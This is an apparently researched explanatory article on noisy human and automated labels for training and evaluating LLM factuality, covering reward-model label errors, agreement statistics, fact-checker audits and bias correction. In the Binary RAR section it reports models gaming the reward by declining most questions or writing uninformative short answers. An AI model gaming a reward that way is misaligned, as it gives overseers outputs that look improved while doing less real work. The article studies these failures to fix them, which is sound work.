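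A low percentage of flagged labels can also be misleading. If annotators consistently overlook errors in assertive answers, a model can learn to predict their wrong labels, so Cleanlab won't flag them. HelpSteer's 3.58% is also hard to reconcile with the initial weighted kappa of only 0.465 for helpfulness ratings in its successor, HelpSteer2.

Pan and colleagues' filter, SelectiveRM, looks for labels that conflict with the rewards of answers with similar meanings, and ignores about as large a share of the data as Cleanlab flagged. They added errors to the training labels of three datasets and measured how much of the variation in the unmodified test labels each method could predict:

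| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Corrected loss (F-correction) | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Older filter (Co-Teaching) | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

The simple correction and the older filter helped about equally, and SelectiveRM helped more. Pan and colleagues warn that SelectiveRM may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. For example, if most annotators accept a popular myth, SelectiveRM would discard the correct label because it conflicts with the labels of similar answers.

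### Does higher agreement give a better reward model?

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons between summaries: one with the highest agreement between annotators, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one sampled at random. The set with a spread of levels produced the most accurate reward model on held-out comparisons, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the worst.

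They attribute this to the difference in quality between the summaries. People agree easily when one summary is obviously bad, but a model learns little from such comparisons. It learns finer distinctions from summaries of similar quality, which people disagree about more often. Choosing only comparisons with high agreement therefore removes mistakes but also changes what the model can learn.

The ranking was different for factual consistency with the source document. Gooding and Mansoor calculated rank correlations between the rewards and expert ratings of news summaries. These are the results for the most accurate version of each model:

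| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

High-agreement data gave the best result for factual consistency, perhaps because most annotators would reject a summary for inventing a fact. But the random sample did almost as well, and the set with a spread of agreement levels did far worse, although both mix easy and hard comparisons. This gap suggests that the correlations depend heavily on which 2,000 comparisons the model was trained on. The study also used models that are now old.

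Later results don't support a simple rule about agreement either. Fang and colleagues' majority labels, which hide disagreement, improved RewardBench accuracy on one dataset and reduced it on another. Afsharrad and colleagues could make a quarter of the labels random without reducing the score, although such errors would have lowered agreement noticeably. Developers should use agreement to find and reduce annotator mistakes, without discarding every comparison that people find difficult.

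### What is known about factuality labels

Nearly all the evidence for these remedies comes from general preferences. On RewardBench and PPE-P, an answer can be better for many reasons besides being true. Pan and colleagues tested their reward models by training language models for safety. One of their three benchmarks, FFT, covers factuality, but they used only its toxicity questions.

Hosking and colleagues measured errors in factuality labels but did not train a reward model on them. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on overall preferences rather than factuality labels, and compared the models with expert ratings of factual consistency, a form of faithfulness. The Thinking-supervised Reward Model was trained on correctness labels, but the error rate of those labels is unknown. None of these studies corrected the errors in a set of factuality labels, retrained the reward model and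 measured whether the resulting language model made fewer false statements.

Until someone runs that experiment, a developer can test a reward model directly for the bias that Hosking and colleagues found. The developer collects cautious answers that each contain one known false statement, then writes two variants of each. One variant corrects the statement and keeps the cautious tone, and the other keeps the false statement but sounds assertive. If the correction raises the reward by 0.5 on average and the assertive tone raises it by 0.8, the model scores the confident falsehood 0.3 higher than the cautious truth. With β at 0.1, optimisation would then multiply the odds of the falsehood relative to the truth by about 20.

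## Checking automated fact-checkers against human labels

A training run can produce far more answers than people can check, so some developers have a language model that can search for evidence label them instead. Human annotators label only a sample of the same claims, and the developer uses agreement on that sample to decide whether to trust the model on the rest. If the human labels are wrong, the developer can reject a good checker or keep a bad one. The same kind of checker can also grade finished models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of long conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, requires answers to cite sources and uses a model that searches the web repeatedly for evidence on each claim.

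### A retrieval-based reward step by step

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduces Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). An answer gets 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of web pages, and 0 if it finds one.

Before training, the researchers picked real user prompts that call for checkable facts. They searched Google using an existing answer to each prompt, saved up to ten pages per prompt, and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, the language model writes eight answers to a prompt. For each answer, a keyword search retrieves the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages. The checker, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the passages and the whole answer at once, without splitting the answer into claims.

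The training algorithm compares each reward $r$ with the other rewards for the same prompt:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Answers with a positive $A$ become more likely. If the checker finds contradictions in seven of the eight answers, the eighth gets an $A$ of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.6. This is the largest $A$ an answer can get, and the eighth answer gets it even if the checker missed an error in it. Missed errors therefore do the most harm on prompts that the model nearly always gets wrong.

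The checker is also instructed to give a 1 to an answer containing information that the passages don't mention. An invented school for a little-known politician therefore lowers the score only if a saved page names a different school. "I don't know" also earns a 1, because it contradicts nothing. A reward that counts supported claims has the opposite weakness, since it penalises true statements when the search finds no evidence for them.

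Chen and colleagues compared Binary RAR with a reward based on VeriScore, software that extracts checkable claims and looks for evidence on each. These are the results for the language model Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Score for general helpfulness (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
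| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

With Binary RAR, the average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). The evaluation counted unsupported claims as wrong, so the model can't have improved its score just by inventing details that no page contradicts. Much of the gain on short answers came from declining to answer, which the model did on 55.2% of the questions in one test. When the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model being trained learned to write very short, uninformative answers.

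Another language model judged the long answers. Chen and colleagues do not report comparing their reward's checker with human labels, so the checker's error rate is unknown.

### What 75% agreement can show

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares a grading model's judgments with people's. The grader, which had web access, looked for errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. People independently assessed the claims it had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand, found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did, and took this as grounds for using the grader.

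The card doesn't give the share of claims that were false. Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, has checked over 2 million claims from real conversations and labelled 87% to 89% of them true. If OpenAI's grader and the human assessors had each marked 12% of the claims false, they would have agreed on at least 76%, even if they never marked the same claim false. So either the validation set had more errors than Arena's figures suggest, or one side marked many more claims false than the other.

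The table shows three ways to reach 75% agreement on 1,000 claims:

| | Half marked false | Grader finds most of what people find | Grader and people find different errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked false by people | 500 | 120 | 120 |
| Marked false by the grader | 500 | 330 | 210 |
| Marked false by both | 375 | 100 | 40 |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Agreement on "false" | 75% | 44% | 24% |

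OpenAI's account of the disagreements fits the last two columns better than the first, but the graders in those two columns differ greatly in quality. The grader in the middle column confirms five in six of the errors people found, while the one in the last column confirms one in three.

Agreement between people is also missing from the card, and the grader's accuracy can't be calculated without it. Suppose that half the claims are false and that everyone errs independently. The same 75% agreement between the grader and a person then leads to these accuracies:

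| Agreement between two people | Accuracy of each person | Accuracy of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 75% | 100% |
| 75% | 85% | 85% |
| 90.5% | 95% | 78% |

OpenAI's inspection could help decide between these cases, but the card doesn't state whether the inspectors knew which label came from the grader. Knowing that could have swayed them. In a blind review, reviewers would see the evidence from both sides but not the source of each label. They would count both the errors people missed and the true claims the grader wrongly flagged, because a grader that flagged everything would also catch more errors than people.

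OpenAI's conclusion is still plausible. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, individual annotators caught only about a fifth of the errors that experts later confirmed. OpenAI also used the grader mainly to compare models, which requires less accuracy than measuring an exact error rate. Suppose one model makes errors in 10% of its claims and its successor in 3.5%, a fall of 65%. A grader that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of true claims would flag 12.5% and 7.6% of the models' claims, a fall of only 39%. If the grader treats both models alike, its mistakes make the improvement look smaller than it is. They could make it look larger if the newer model's errors are harder to spot.

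### A blind audit of 300 claims

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published in October 2026, supplies several of the figures missing from the GPT-5 card. Two of the researchers behind the reproducibility study independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They read up to ten search results per claim and could not use their own knowledge. The comparison counts "cannot tell" as unsupported, as VeriScore does, and each row covers only some of the 300 claims:

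| Comparison | Claims | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator and VeriScore | 261 | 79.7% | 0.58 |
| Second annotator and VeriScore | 289 | 75.1% | 0.49 |
| The two annotators | 261 | 77.8% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore and the label both annotators chose | 203 | 84.2% | 0.65 |

VeriScore agrees with each human annotator about as well as the annotators agree with each other, but its "supported" verdicts are more reliable than its "unsupported" ones. On claims where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts and only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The 65% figure is based on about 81 claims, so the true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 75%.

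The sample contained equal numbers of supported and unsupported verdicts, so the overall agreement rates don't apply to ordinary answers. The confirmation rates are more useful because a developer can combine them with the usual mix of verdicts. In biographies by the untrained model, VeriScore accepted an average of 12.0 of 27.6 claims, or 43%. If 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones have support, then about 62% of all the claims do. This estimate is rough because it leaves out claims on which the annotators disagreed, but it suggests that a reward based on VeriScore would penalise many claims that its own search results support.

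Changing the evidence source affects the verdicts even more. When the researchers checked each biography against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for models that wrote full answers. None of the five training methods they compared changed those models' scores by that much.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, also found that a checker's agreement with human labels depends on its source of evidence. Three people with full internet access labelled 786 claims from biographies, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77. FActScore, which checks claims against one Wikipedia page, matched their majority label on 70% of the claims. SAFE, which runs five web searches per claim, matched it on 84%. The researchers' own checker, BAFE, uses Wikipedia first and runs one web search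 if that fails. It matched on 89% and cost about $0.07 per answer, compared with $0.49 for SAFE.

BAFE's 89% agreement with human labels is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the 786 claims people labeled as supported. BAFE rated between 90.5% and 94.5% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies as supported, depending on the biography's length. If people labeled a similar share of the 786 claims as supported, a program that accepted every claim would have matched the human labels about as often as BAFE did.

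More searching doesn't necessarily help. Zhao and colleagues noticed that SAFE's repeated searches often returned duplicates and that irrelevant results could mislead it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* recommends giving the model a curated database of evidence instead, but notes that one is hard to build and keep current across many topics.

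### Testing with planted errors

A developer can avoid relying on human labels by putting errors into the text. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a language model write two long factual answers to each question, then added false statements to one. The unaltered answer counts as the better one. The researchers tested several automated annotators with and without a fact-checking tool, which splits both answers into claims, searches for each claim, and passes the results to a model that makes the final choice.

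With a one-line instruction to pick the better text, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time alone and 81% with the search tool. With a longer prompt that also asked it to write its own answer first, it scored 78% alone and 80% with the tool. The longer prompt alone therefore produced most of the improvement that the tool did. Developers should measure the gain from adding search against a well-prompted model, because a weak baseline makes the tool look much more valuable.

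Three human annotators picked the right answer 76.8% of the time when they chose one, and called 18% of the comparisons ties. If coin tosses settled the ties, their accuracy would be about 72%. The automated annotators with search beat these non-experts, which supports OpenAI's finding that a grader can detect errors that people miss.

Labels based on planted errors can be wrong, because the model may have made mistakes of its own in the "better" answer. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the errors models make naturally, such as a plausible but wrong date for an obscure event. They are useful for testing whether a checker detects errors at all, but its accuracy on them isn't a reliable estimate of its accuracy during training.

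### When all the judges are models

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used language models instead of human annotators for all labelling. Four models answered 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using retrieved passages that sometimes lacked the answer. Another model labelled the 2,400 responses, and three more repeated the labelling as a check. Among the 1,139 responses that attempted an answer, pairs of labelling models gave the same faithfulness label 84.3% of the time. Kappa was only 0.379, because 86% of the labels were "fully supported" and chance alone would produce 74.7% agreement.

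Franzone and colleagues turned the labels into 1,220 preference pairs, then rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels. The preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in only 1.2%. This is reassuring about the dataset as a whole but much less so about faithfulness. In 957 of the pairs, one response attempted an answer and the other declined. That difference is easy to recognise, and 99.8% of these pairs kept the same preferred answer. The other 263 pairs depended on faithfulness, correctness or completeness. The published totals imply that only about 164 of them (62%) kept the same preferred answer, and most of the rest became ties.

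None of these figures compares the judges with people. Four models could agree that a passage supports a legal conclusion when a lawyer would say it doesn't.

### "As good as one more human"

A common standard for replacing an annotator with a model is that the model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, applied this standard to 14 classification tasks from political science. Thirteen models and the three researchers labelled 100 texts per task using the same written instructions. In the seven tasks where people agreed more, the average alpha among people was 0.61, and the average alpha between people and each model except the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, it was 0.28 among people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models.

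People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the more reliable tasks, models matched a person's label 89% of the time when two other people agreed on the text's label, but 66% when those two disagreed. For one task, clearer instructions raised agreement between people (alpha) from 0.27 to 0.64 and improved most of the recent models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's disagreement with a human label often reflects ambiguity and shouldn't automatically count as the model's mistake.

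Their tasks involved judging things like whether a text discusses taxes or uses moral rhetoric, and all the evidence was in the text. Checking whether a statement is true also requires finding the right source, so the result doesn't transfer directly to factuality labels.

The standard is also easy to meet when people barely agree. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) developed a formal version in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*. They replaced one human annotator at a time with GPT-4o mini and tested whether alpha stayed within a margin based on the difference between two groups of people. The model passed for film ratings but failed for the truthfulness of political statements, where the p-value was 0.155 and passing required a value below 0.05.

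Alpha for the political statements was only 0.098 among people. It was 0.100 when the model replaced one person and 0.090 when random labels did. The model failed the test, but random labels also failed and came closer to passing, with a p-value of 0.092. Replacing one person in a group of 43 hardly changes alpha, especially when people agreed so little to begin with. The model's failure is therefore only weak evidence against it, and a pass would also have been weak evidence in its favor.

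Even with reliable annotators, the standard can fail because it tests one model at a time. Suppose people are right on 94.7% of a balanced set of claims and err independently, so two of them agree on 90%. Suppose also that three models are equally accurate but all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same web pages. Each model agrees with each person on 90% of the claims and passes. A majority of three people is wrong on 0.8% of claims, while a majority of the three models is wrong on 5.3%. People can share errors too, but in this example the test does not detect that a panel of models is almost seven times worse than a panel of people. Training then magnifies the models' shared mistakes, just as it magnifies mistakes shared by annotators.

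Using judges from different companies reduces one source of shared error. For its FACTS Grounding benchmark, Google DeepMind (2024) combined models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic because a judge might favour answers from its own model family, and checked the judges' agreement with human raters. By contrast, OpenAI graded answers to two public sets of factual prompts with o3, which was also one of the models being compared. The grader's web access should have corrected some errors it shared with those models. Judges from different companies can still share errors because they draw on many of the same web pages.

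A developer can use a set of carefully checked claims to measure how often two models are wrong about the same claim. If each model is wrong on 5.3% of claims and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 0.3%. If both are wrong on the same 4%, adding the second model to the panel achieves little.

Nakamura and colleagues propose using disagreement between models to find ambiguous texts, then reporting a range instead of forcing a label on each one. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 claims are ambiguous and 800 of the other 920 are supported. The share of supported claims is then between 80%, if all the ambiguous claims are counted as unsupported, and 88%, if they are all counted as supported. The simple version of this method assumes that the labels on unambiguous claims are right. A falsehood that every model accepts would look unambiguous, so people need to check both the claims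 on which models disagree and a random sample of claims for ambiguity and errors.

### Correcting a biased checker with a small human sample

A checker can be useful even if its labels are biased, provided that the developer measures the bias. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, combines a large set of machine labels with a small random sample that also has human labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give a general formula, which takes this form for the share of false claims:

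$$\hat q = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar m_N - \bar m_n)$$

Here $\bar h_n$ is the share of the $n$ sampled claims that people label false, $\bar m_n$ is the share of them that the model labels false, and $\bar m_N$ is the share of claims in the large set that the model labels false. If the model labels a larger share false in the large set than in the sample, the sample probably contains too few false claims, and the formula raises the human estimate. The weight λ controls the size of the adjustment.

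Suppose a checker labels 100,000 claims and marks 21% false. Experts label a random 500 and mark 60 false (12%). The checker marks 100 of the same 500 false (20%), including 50 of the experts' 60. The possible estimates are:

| Method | Estimated share of false claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 21.0% | None that accounts for its bias |
| Experts alone | 12.0% | 9.2% to 14.8% |
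| Corrected, λ = 1 | 13.0% | 10.0% to 16.0% |
| Corrected, λ = 0.475 | 12.5% | 10.2% to 14.8% |

With λ = 1, the correction is slightly less precise than ignoring the checker, because the checker and the experts disagree on 12% of the claims. The best λ is the covariance of the expert and checker labels divided by the variance of the checker labels, which is 0.076/0.16 = 0.475 here. This λ gives the same precision as about 760 expert labels would without the checker.

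To estimate the share of false claims to within two percentage points, a developer would need about 1,010 expert labels without a checker, or 670 with this one. If a better checker flagged 65 of the 500 claims, including 55 of the 60 that experts labeled false, about 260 expert labels would be enough. More machine labels can't replace the experts entirely, because the uncertainty about the checker's bias depends on the number of claims the experts label.

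The method treats the human labels as correct. If OpenAI is right that its grader catches errors that people miss, correcting the grader with ordinary annotators' labels would move its estimate further from the truth. The developer should therefore label the small sample as carefully as it can, using specialists, open search and blind adjudication. The sample also has to be random, or weighted to match the full set. The audit of VeriScore would need weights because it sampled equal numbers of each verdict.

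A corrected average doesn't identify which of the 100,000 labels are wrong, but the same method of correction works during training. The developer calculates the training update from the human labels, adds the update from the large machine-labelled set, and subtracts the update from machine labels on the human sample. On average, the result is the update the developer would have got if humans had labelled everything.

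With few human labels, that update varies a lot from batch to batch. Frankel and colleagues accept some bias in return for more stable updates. When there are far more machine labels than human ones, the best weight on the human labels is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + V}$$

where $B$ is the bias of an update based on machine labels and $V$ is the lowest variance that an unbiased update can reach. If $B^2$ is a quarter of $V$, the weight is 0.2, and the expected squared error is a fifth of what the best unbiased update would have. The method estimates both quantities during training. In experiments with scarce human feedback, it did better than earlier ways of combining the two kinds of labels.

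The largest of those experiments used general preferences and school mathematics, so the method's value for factuality labels is untested. The method's weight also depends on the checker's average bias across all the training data. A checker that is right about nearly everything but always accepts one medical myth would have a small average bias, so the method would also rely on its labels for that myth.
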